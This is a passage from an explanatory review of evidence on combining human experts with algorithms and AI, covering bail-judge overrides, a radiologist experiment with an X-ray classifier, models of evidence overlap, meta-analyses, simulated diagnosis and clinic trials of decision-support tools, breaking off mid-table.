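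Overrides can be valuable when the system has the wrong data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives such errors, along with unusual facts about a case, as reasons to let judges overrule a rule. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a software fault produced incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although the staff did not know about the fault. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that this happened even when overruling the score required a supervisor's approval. But it also cites work in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, so a human check may not catch the worst errors.

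The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from a 2025 journal article by Angelova and colleagues. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. A points system scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

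A judge might overrule the algorithm only because they want to release more or fewer people. To separate this preference from skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, the researchers asked how many would have committed misconduct (missed a court date or been arrested again) if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

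Some of that 80 per cent had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how many of them would have committed misconduct if released. The court assigned judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Suppose that, among low-scoring defendants, judges who released 80 per cent saw misconduct in 14 per cent of those released, and judges who released 90 per cent saw it in 16 per cent. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives an estimate of 18 per cent for the whole group. Without a method like this, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, because they would have had to allow for both the best and the worst behaviour from every jailed defendant.

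Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by overriding it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Following the algorithm in every case would therefore have lowered the average misconduct rate, but letting only the best judges overrule it would have lowered it further.

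It would be hard for a court to identify the better judges. They were similar to the rest in age, political affiliation and experience, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably, even with more than three years of data.

High- and low-performing judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in its data, but they differed in how they used other information. Low-performing judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct well. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, high-performing judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while low-performing judges attached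 more to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the evidence on these differences as suggestive because there were only 62 judges.

Even the successful overrides are not clear evidence that a person has to remain in the task. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report listed facts that the algorithm did not use, including homelessness and signs of mental illness, but that a newer system could extract from the text. Because the judges usually relied on this report, the study provides little evidence about experts who can gather information themselves, such as a doctor examining a patient. A more sophisticated algorithm might not have helped without extra information, since the points system predicted misconduct almost as well as the kind of algorithm that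 Kleinberg and colleagues used.

### How people respond to a new tool

Records can show how accurate experts are on average and what kinds of mistake they make, but records from before a tool is introduced cannot show how people will use it. The estimate that New York could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people assumes that the algorithm's ranking decides who goes free. If judges only receive its advice, the result depends on when they follow it. A 2018 study by Stevenson found that when Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score, the release rate rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

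A recommendation can also change decisions without providing any new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. This may be because judges expect less blame if someone they release on a system's recommendation commits a crime. An analyst who treated the recommendation only as a prediction would have missed this effect.

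New York now has its own release assessment. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that researchers at the Data Collaborative for Justice found judges relied on it only to a limited extent in felony cases. The researchers recommend more training and feedback for judges, but lack of understanding may not be the only reason for the limited use. In interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that they cited risk scores selectively, often to justify harsh decisions while under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Training judges to understand the scores would not remove those pressures.

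## Controlled experiments on people, AI and the two together

Records of past decisions seldom show how the same person would decide the same case with and without an algorithm's advice. An experiment can make this comparison and can also measure the AI alone, which is necessary to test for synergy. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did both with radiologists who read chest X-rays, and also varied whether the radiologists knew the patient's history.

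### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues recruited most of the 227 radiologists through companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals, and the rest from a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists assessed past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They saw the X-ray in every experimental condition, and in some they also saw the AI's predictions, the clinical history or both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, laboratory results and vital signs such as temperature.

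For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said which ones needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories: airspace opacity, which includes the pale patches that pneumonia causes, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The AI was an image classifier called CheXpert, trained on 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients. It used only the X-ray, so the patient's history was contextual information.

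Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so nobody knows for certain what all these patients had. Agarwal and colleagues compared each answer with the judgement of five experienced chest specialists, who had read the film and the history. An abnormality counted as present if the probabilities the specialists gave averaged above 50 per cent. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with the panel, and an AI that correctly flagged something all five had missed would count as wrong. The main results were much the same under several other ways of setting the standard.

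Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so the researchers compared each radiologist's performance across conditions, using three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 cases each, 15 in each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 read all their cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget the AI's earlier prediction. In the third, the remaining 35 read 50 cases each, first without the AI and then with it.

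The researchers measured the AI's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the abnormality than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's probability estimate with the AI's reached 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

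Yet the AI's advice did not make the participants more accurate on average, so there was no augmentation and therefore no synergy. They had not ignored the advice, since seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18 per cent. Readings also took about 4 per cent longer with the AI's advice. The clinical history did help, reducing the average distance from the panel's verdict by 4.0 per cent.

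Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a probability close to zero, and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. Advice also improved the performance of those who had been unsure and worsened that of those who had been confident that the patient did not have the abnormality. Somebody who uses advice correctly does at least as well on average with more information as with less, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own evidence in the wrong way.

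### Two errors in combining the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist arrives at a probability with this equation:

log(reported odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who combined everything correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them.

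Agarwal and colleagues estimate that b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. They call this automation neglect. The equation also fitted the data much better on the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same film. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect, and it leads people to count the same evidence twice.

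Suppose a fifth of the patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a patch that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others. This multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even, and the radiologist puts the probability at 50 per cent. The AI also gives 50 per cent, based entirely on the same patch. The right answer is still 50 per cent, but a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent will multiply the odds by 4 again and report 80 per cent.

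Suppose that the AI gives 30 per cent. Its figure already includes the patch, so if it is still only 30 per cent, something else on the film must count against pneumonia, and the radiologist should come down to 30. But 30 per cent is higher than the 20 per cent of patients who have pneumonia, so the radiologist may take it as a further sign of the disease, count the patch twice and wrongly go up to 63 per cent.

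The table shows both cases and a third in which the AI is nearly certain that the patient does not have pneumonia. The radiologist starts at 50 per cent each time and has no evidence except the patch.

| AI's probability | Correct answer | Double counting, full weight on the AI | Double counting, with b = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 11% | 37% |
| 30% | 30% | 63% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 59% |

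The last column resembles what happened in the experiment. Advice improves the radiologist's answer when the AI is confident that the disease is absent, and makes it worse when the AI is unsure. Giving the AI too little weight limits the harm in the lower two rows but also loses most of the benefit in the top one. If underweighting the AI were the radiologists' only error, its advice would still help them, because they would move in the right direction, though not far enough.

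Agarwal and colleagues tested the explanation by grouping the radiologists' assessments according to the effect double counting should have on them. Error here is the distance between the reported probability and the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predicted effect of double counting | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
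| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to about +0.002, which is why the average effect was so close to zero.

The evidence that radiologists made some mistake is stronger than the evidence that they made these two. The researchers had not registered the comparison of models in advance, and other models might fit the data as well as the one they selected. Forty-eight per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

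### Dividing the films between radiologists and the AI

If AI advice harms as often as it helps, a hospital might do better to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI, a radiologist or both together should decide it. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing to run.

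Whether it is worthwhile to pay a radiologist depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. Suppose that in some group of cases the radiologist would make fewer errors than the AI, and that the difference is equivalent to 5 missed diagnoses per 100 patients. Paying the radiologist costs $1,000 per 100 patients, so it is worthwhile if a missed diagnosis costs more than $200.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, but never many more than half. Even when missed diagnoses are so expensive that the cost of the radiologist's time hardly matters, the AI should decide 49 per cent of cases alone, because a radiologist would not improve on its decisions. In most of the other 51 per cent, the radiologist should decide without seeing the AI's prediction. The division that minimises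 errors would also save a hospital $4.90 of the $10 it would otherwise spend on each patient.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". They therefore favour case splitting over decision support, although the American regulator has mostly approved radiology tools that support a doctor. Their conclusion depends on the two errors radiologists make in combining the evidence. If radiologists combined it correctly, the best arrangement at high stakes would be to show them the AI's predictions in most cases and let the AI decide alone only where the radiologist's information could not change the decision.

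The calculation treats one abnormality at a time, while a patient may have several. It also assumes that radiologists would read their share of the films as they did in the experiment. In practice, they would know that the AI had not settled these cases, so they might read them differently. The AI also had no access to the clinical history. A newer system that used the history could take over some of the cases in which radiologists did better, so the 51 per cent is not a lasting estimate of how much work needs a person.

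### Why overlap favours the AI alone

Two sources can be very useful together if they draw on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of patients who have it and 1 per cent of those who do not. If one flags a patient and there is no result from the other, the patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent.

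If the AI's flag always repeats the doctor's, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5 per cent. But a doctor who believes the flags are independent will think it is 83.1 per cent, and may order a dangerous treatment that the patient almost certainly does not need.

Amin and colleagues built a model to find out when this error, which they call correlation neglect, makes the AI better on its own. In the model, a person and an AI estimate some quantity from many small pieces of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a source with twice the precision has half the variance. If k is the precision of what is known beforehand, h that of the person's evidence, a that of the AI's evidence and s the overlap, the average squared errors are:

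- person alone: 1/(k + h)
- AI alone: 1/(k + a)
- person with AI: 1/T + 2sa/T², where T = k + h + a

In the last formula, 1/T is the error the pair would have if their evidence did not overlap. The other term is the extra error from overlap, which arises partly because the AI offers less new evidence and partly because the person counts the shared evidence twice.

Suppose k and h are both 1 and a is 1.5. The error is 0.50 for the person alone and 0.40 for the AI alone. If a quarter of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, the two together have an error of 0.35, which is synergy. If the overlap is 60 per cent, their error is 0.43, so the AI still helps the person but does better alone.

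Setting the error of the AI alone equal to that of the person with the AI gives the automation threshold, which is the precision above which the AI does better alone than an assisted person:

a = [h − 2sk + √((h − 2sk)² + 8sh(k + h))] / 4s

The table shows this threshold for k = h = 1, along with the precision the AI needs before its advice helps the person at all.

| Overlap | Precision at which advice starts to help | Automation threshold |
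|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any | 5.74 |
| 25% | Any | 2.56 |
| 50% | Any | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an overlap of 25 per cent, the AI has to be more than two and a half times as precise as the person before it does better alone than the two do together. With an overlap of 60 per cent, it has to be only about a fifth more precise than the person. At that overlap, weak AI worsens the person's performance, and the two work well together only within a narrow range of AI precision. At 75 per cent that range disappears, so the organisation should use the person alone until the AI is more precise, and the AI alone after that.

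Amin and colleagues argue that better AI does not necessarily change the overlap between its evidence and what doctors already know. If a new system takes in more evidence from the same pool, such as medical records, doctors should already know about the same proportion of it. The overlap would change if the system gained access to a new kind of evidence, for example from a bedside camera. They recommend training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

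They also conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. Their own model does not guarantee this, because the AI's precision cannot exceed that of all the evidence it can obtain. If a person can observe much that the AI cannot, the AI may never reach the threshold. The threshold exists only because people double count. In the model, a person who combined the evidence correctly would always improve on the AI alone, although the improvement might be worth less than their wages.

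The model explains how an accurate adviser can do harm, but nobody has used it to estimate the overlap in a real task. The model also assumes that people give the AI's evidence its full weight, which the radiologists did not, so its thresholds do not apply directly to the X-ray experiment.

### Pooled results from other experiments

One experiment with one AI may be unusual, so reviews average the results of many. They usually express these results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. Suppose doctors average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the AI alone averages 78.8, and doctors with the AI average 75.3. Ignoring the correction, g for augmentation is (75.3 − 70)/10 = 0.53. For synergy, the comparison is with whichever scores higher alone, here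 the AI, so g is (75.3 − 78.8)/10 = −0.35.

These invented scores reproduce the two averages in the October 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The table shows them next to the results of the 2024 review.

| | 2024 review | October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Evidence | 370 effects from 106 experiments | 1,955 effects from 420 papers |
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
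| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effects used for synergy | 370 | 171 |

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the 2024 review, included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. A possible explanation is that people are poor at telling when to rely on advice, but someone who is better than the AI at a task may also be better at recognising its mistakes.

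The newer review's 171 effects for synergy come from only 54 experiments. The AI helped people most when it was better than they were, which is also when an organisation has the most reason to ask whether it needs the person. It remains uncertain whether dividing the work between people and AI improves results, because the experiments that divided it may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants.

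Averages of g are hard to apply to a particular decision. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on the same scale does not make them equally valuable. The size of g also depends on how much the participants differ. A gain of 5 points gives a g of 0.5 in a group with a standard deviation of 10, but 1.0 in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 5.

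The results also vary widely. In the newer review, about 94 per cent of the variation in synergy was due to real differences between experiments rather than chance. The figure for the 2024 review was 97.7 per cent, according to Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They warn that most experiments in the 2024 review used simple classifiers that predate today's language models, so its averages may not describe work with current systems. The newer review partly addresses this concern, since it covers only generative AI and still finds no synergy on average.

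Vaccaro and colleagues name other limits. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Smaller experiments tended to report larger augmentation, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The result for synergy stayed negative without the eight most unusual experiments, though g changed from −0.35 to −0.20.

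Comparing a combination with the better of the person and the AI is also a demanding test. An organisation may not know beforehand which is better, so it could reasonably choose a combination that is slightly worse than the better one but much better than the other. But if it has measured both and the AI is clearly better, these reviews give it little reason to expect that adding a person to every case will improve the results.

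### Simulated diagnosis

The radiologists only had to interpret information that others had collected. A doctor making a diagnosis also decides what to ask and which tests to order, and each answer affects what is worth asking next. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested an AI system, MAI-DxO, on this longer task. It uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, questioning the simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis.

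Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

These results are strong evidence that algorithms can handle many interacting sources of information. The journal's cases are difficult because doctors have to combine clues that mean little on their own. The system also did well on ordinary emergencies, so its advantage was not limited to rare diseases that a generalist may never have seen.

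The comparison with physicians is less clear. Margondai and colleagues criticised a 2025 version of the research for not letting physicians use search engines or consult colleagues. The new study allowed reference materials, which raised the physicians' accuracy on the hard cases from 22 to 36 per cent, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The physicians still worked alone. A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, whom the study did not include. A hospital can therefore infer that the system would beat a lone generalist on these cases, but not that it would beat the people who would normally handle them.

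Much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel arrangement added more, as Сизов also reports. The accuracy figures compare the AI alone with physicians alone, so they don't show whether a physician working with the system would do better than the system by itself.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used records of real emergency patients whom doctors had already treated. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in diagnosing patients and deciding how to manage their care, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). In one case, the model identified a history of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, as a possible explanation for the patient's symptoms.

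### The cost of the care that AI recommends

An accurate diagnosis is not enough if reaching it requires every available test. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a 200-case comparison, published in *NEJM AI*, in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those of physicians. The title of Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) indicates that these physicians were treating the patients.

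MAI-DxO, by contrast, chose tests with lower estimated costs than the physicians did in Microsoft's simulation, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The two studies used different cases and systems, so they do not contradict each other. The results probably differ partly because Microsoft designed MAI-DxO to weigh the expected value of each test against its price. A language model without instructions to limit costs may order another test as if it were a harmless precaution.

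In terms of the economic model of prediction and judgement, the designers of MAI-DxO encoded some of the judgement that a doctor would otherwise supply. If that explains the savings, the high cost of what ordinary language models recommend is a reason to specify their aim better, but not necessarily to keep a doctor in every case.

A more expensive plan may also be better. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that emergency doctors tested too few high-risk patients as well as too many low-risk ones, so some extra tests would be worth their price. The ratio of 3.2 does not distinguish useful extra tests from wasted ones. But a hospital that replaced a doctor with a language model to save on wages could spend far more on tests and referrals than it saved. Li and colleagues' model would not capture this loss, because it includes the costs of labour and the AI but not of the actions the AI recommends.

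### What the experiments leave out

The experiments used past or simulated patients, so participants may have taken less care than they would when someone's health was at stake. However, the radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read the same films for Stanford, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the results. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain their trouble with the AI's advice. Fear of a lawsuit is harder to reproduce in an experiment, and a radiologist who could be sued for ignoring a warning might follow the AI more often.

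Most experiments are also too short to show what people learn. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's predictions and answered questions about how it worked. That may be too little to learn when to trust it, even though about 60 per cent had used some AI tool before. With months of feedback, they might learn which predictions add something to what they can see themselves. Agarwal and colleagues call for research on whether training or experience would help. This matters a good deal because their case for dividing the films depends on errors that people might learn to avoid.

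Long use could also make people worse at working without the AI. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found a growth that could become cancerous in 22.4 per cent of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths, so the drop may not reflect a loss of skill. If such losses do occur, people employed to catch the AI's mistakes may gradually become less able to do so.

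The other large omission is what a doctor learns in person. This matters little for radiologists, who often work remotely without meeting the patient. In a simulated diagnosis, however, the patient's answers come from a written case, so neither the doctor nor the AI can notice that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest or hesitates before answering. Someone has also already chosen which facts to record, which makes the task easier for both but can leave out a rare decisive fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

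This omission probably favours the AI, since physicians in the simulation could not use their skill at examining patients. But the size of the advantage is unclear, and a nurse could collect some of the same information for the AI. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are preparing to study the system with real patients. Researchers have already run trials of this kind on several decision-support tools.

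## Trials of decision support in working clinics

An experiment on past patients can measure the quality of decisions made with decision-support software, but not whether the software helps patients recover or whether busy doctors would use it. Answering those questions takes a trial in which some clinicians treat patients with the software and others treat similar patients without it.

### The Penda Health trial

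Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in medicine and often no senior colleague to consult. In 2025, the clinics tested AI Consult, a program inside their electronic records. When a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis, the program sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can then continue without changing anything.

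Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who had seen the advice for one patient might remember it when treating the next. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered harm, for example from a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

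Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

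The control group did slightly better in the raw figures, but the AI Consult group did better after adjustment. This can happen when the two groups' patients are spread differently across clinics. At one Penda clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. In the invented example below, patients do better with AI at both clinics but worse overall, because most patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failures are common.

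| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with few failures | 10 of 800 (1.25%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Clinic with many failures | 10 of 200 (5%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Both clinics | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) |

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. They estimate that AI Consult's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, and conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Failures are rare, so the benefit would be modest in absolute terms, but preventing 13 of roughly 20 failures would cut the failure rate by about two-thirds. The trial therefore leaves open a wide range of effects.

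The researchers suggest several reasons for the result. A patient's recovery depends on many things besides the consultation, and two weeks may be too short to see the benefits of better care. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so its standard of care may already have been high.

### Better notes and patients' health

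The expert panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. The notes are imperfect evidence of better decisions because clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into them, although the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents the ratings as an improvement in clinical decision-making. The researchers found no clear improvement in more specific measures of care, such as whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever or diagnosed high blood pressure.

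AI Consult might still save money. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, while the language model cost $0.04 per patient. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, and the $0.04 leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

An earlier study at 15 of the same clinics also found better notes but no clear improvement in patients' health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, but ran the project as quality improvement, not as a formal clinical trial. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked there. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and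 found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls eight days after their visits, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the control group said they were not feeling better. Chance could explain this difference, and about 60 per cent of patients did not answer the call.

The results of the two studies can be reconciled. The earlier study's figures imply that more than half of the control group's visits contained a treatment error, yet treatment failed for only about 2 per cent of patients in the later trial. Most errors therefore had no consequence detectable in a telephone call two weeks later. For example, many infections clear up even if the clinician prescribes the wrong drug. If AI Consult reduced treatment failures by 13 per cent, as it did treatment errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0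 to 1.74 per cent. Detecting a fall of that size reliably would require more than 120,000 patients under the later trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering.

These errors are also evidence that Penda's clinicians had room to improve. An earlier set of computerised rules, together with other quality-improvement work, had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent. But the rules covered only some common conditions, and mistakes in history-taking and diagnosis remained frequent.

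Penda also did more to promote the tool in the earlier study. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved nearly as often as the control group, for whom the program recorded warnings but did not show them. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the control group. Treatment errors were 4 per cent less common in the AI group than in the control group in the first month, a difference that could have been chance, and 13 per cent less common afterwards.

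Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives, and clinicians may have used the tool less effectively as a result. Their trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in its control group may already have learned from using AI Consult for several weeks.

### Certified software that saved time

Sometimes a tool makes no difference to accuracy because its advice is no better than what doctors can find for themselves. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model product certified in Europe for medical use. In the trial, 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three written cases of rare disease. Because it used written cases, the trial resembled the experiments on past cases more than it resembled the Penda trial.

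Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a trial in which doctors first gave a diagnosis unaided. Half of them then used Prof. Valmed, and the rest used their normal resources.

| | With Prof. Valmed | With normal resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

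Doctors did better with Prof. Valmed than with no help, but they also did better with an ordinary search. The software alone was right 33.3 per cent of the time, so a doctor who always accepted its first suggestion would have done about as well as the AI group. The researchers found signs that many doctors relied on the software too much.

Halving the time spent on a case without losing accuracy is valuable. But doctors using Prof. Valmed were on average 57 per cent confident in diagnoses that were right a third of the time, and the control group was overconfident too. In a clinic, an overconfident doctor might skip a test that would have revealed a wrong diagnosis, but a trial with written cases cannot measure how often this would happen.

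Results may differ with other users and software. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than students with conventional resources. The students with the model also outperformed the model alone, which is synergy, but they took longer than those with conventional resources, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287. ALLIANCE used only three cases, so a different choice of diseases could also have changed its result considerably.

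### How a correct recommendation gets lost

Even accurate advice can help a patient only if the clinician sees it in time. Some Penda clinicians wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so a warning about a prescription could appear after the patient already had the drugs. The program also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, until its developers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

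Clinicians see some advice only if they request or open it. They had to press a button to use the first version of AI Consult, and did so in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then made the program run automatically, although clinicians still have to open the yellow advice.

Doctors in emergency departments may stop using a tool altogether. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of one emergency department, and only one unit had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68 to 30 per cent during the study. The average patient stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

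Each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28 per cent. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21 per cent chance four hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but a growing queue of patients would have the same effect. Doctors were also much more likely to use the system for radiology consultations, so they may have skipped it when they expected little benefit.

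A clinician who reads the advice may not believe it. Clinicians may start to ignore warnings if too many are trivial, and Penda's developers adjusted AI Consult's instructions several times to prevent this. Those who pay attention can still give the advice the wrong weight, as the radiologists did with the AI's predictions.

Clinicians may also follow only part of the advice. Agweyu and colleagues' panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. In most of these, clinicians had followed at least some of the advice, since they rejected it entirely in only 232. A clinician might, for example, add a missing detail to the history but leave an unnecessary antibiotic on the prescription.

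A better decision may not affect the outcome researchers measure. The patient might have recovered anyway, or might not be able to afford the drug. In an emergency department, a good recommendation cannot shorten a patient's stay if the delay is due to a lack of beds.

Small losses at each step add up quickly. The table follows 1,000 correct recommendations, with invented probabilities for each step.

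| Step | Probability of passing | Recommendations remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives in time | 90% | 900 |
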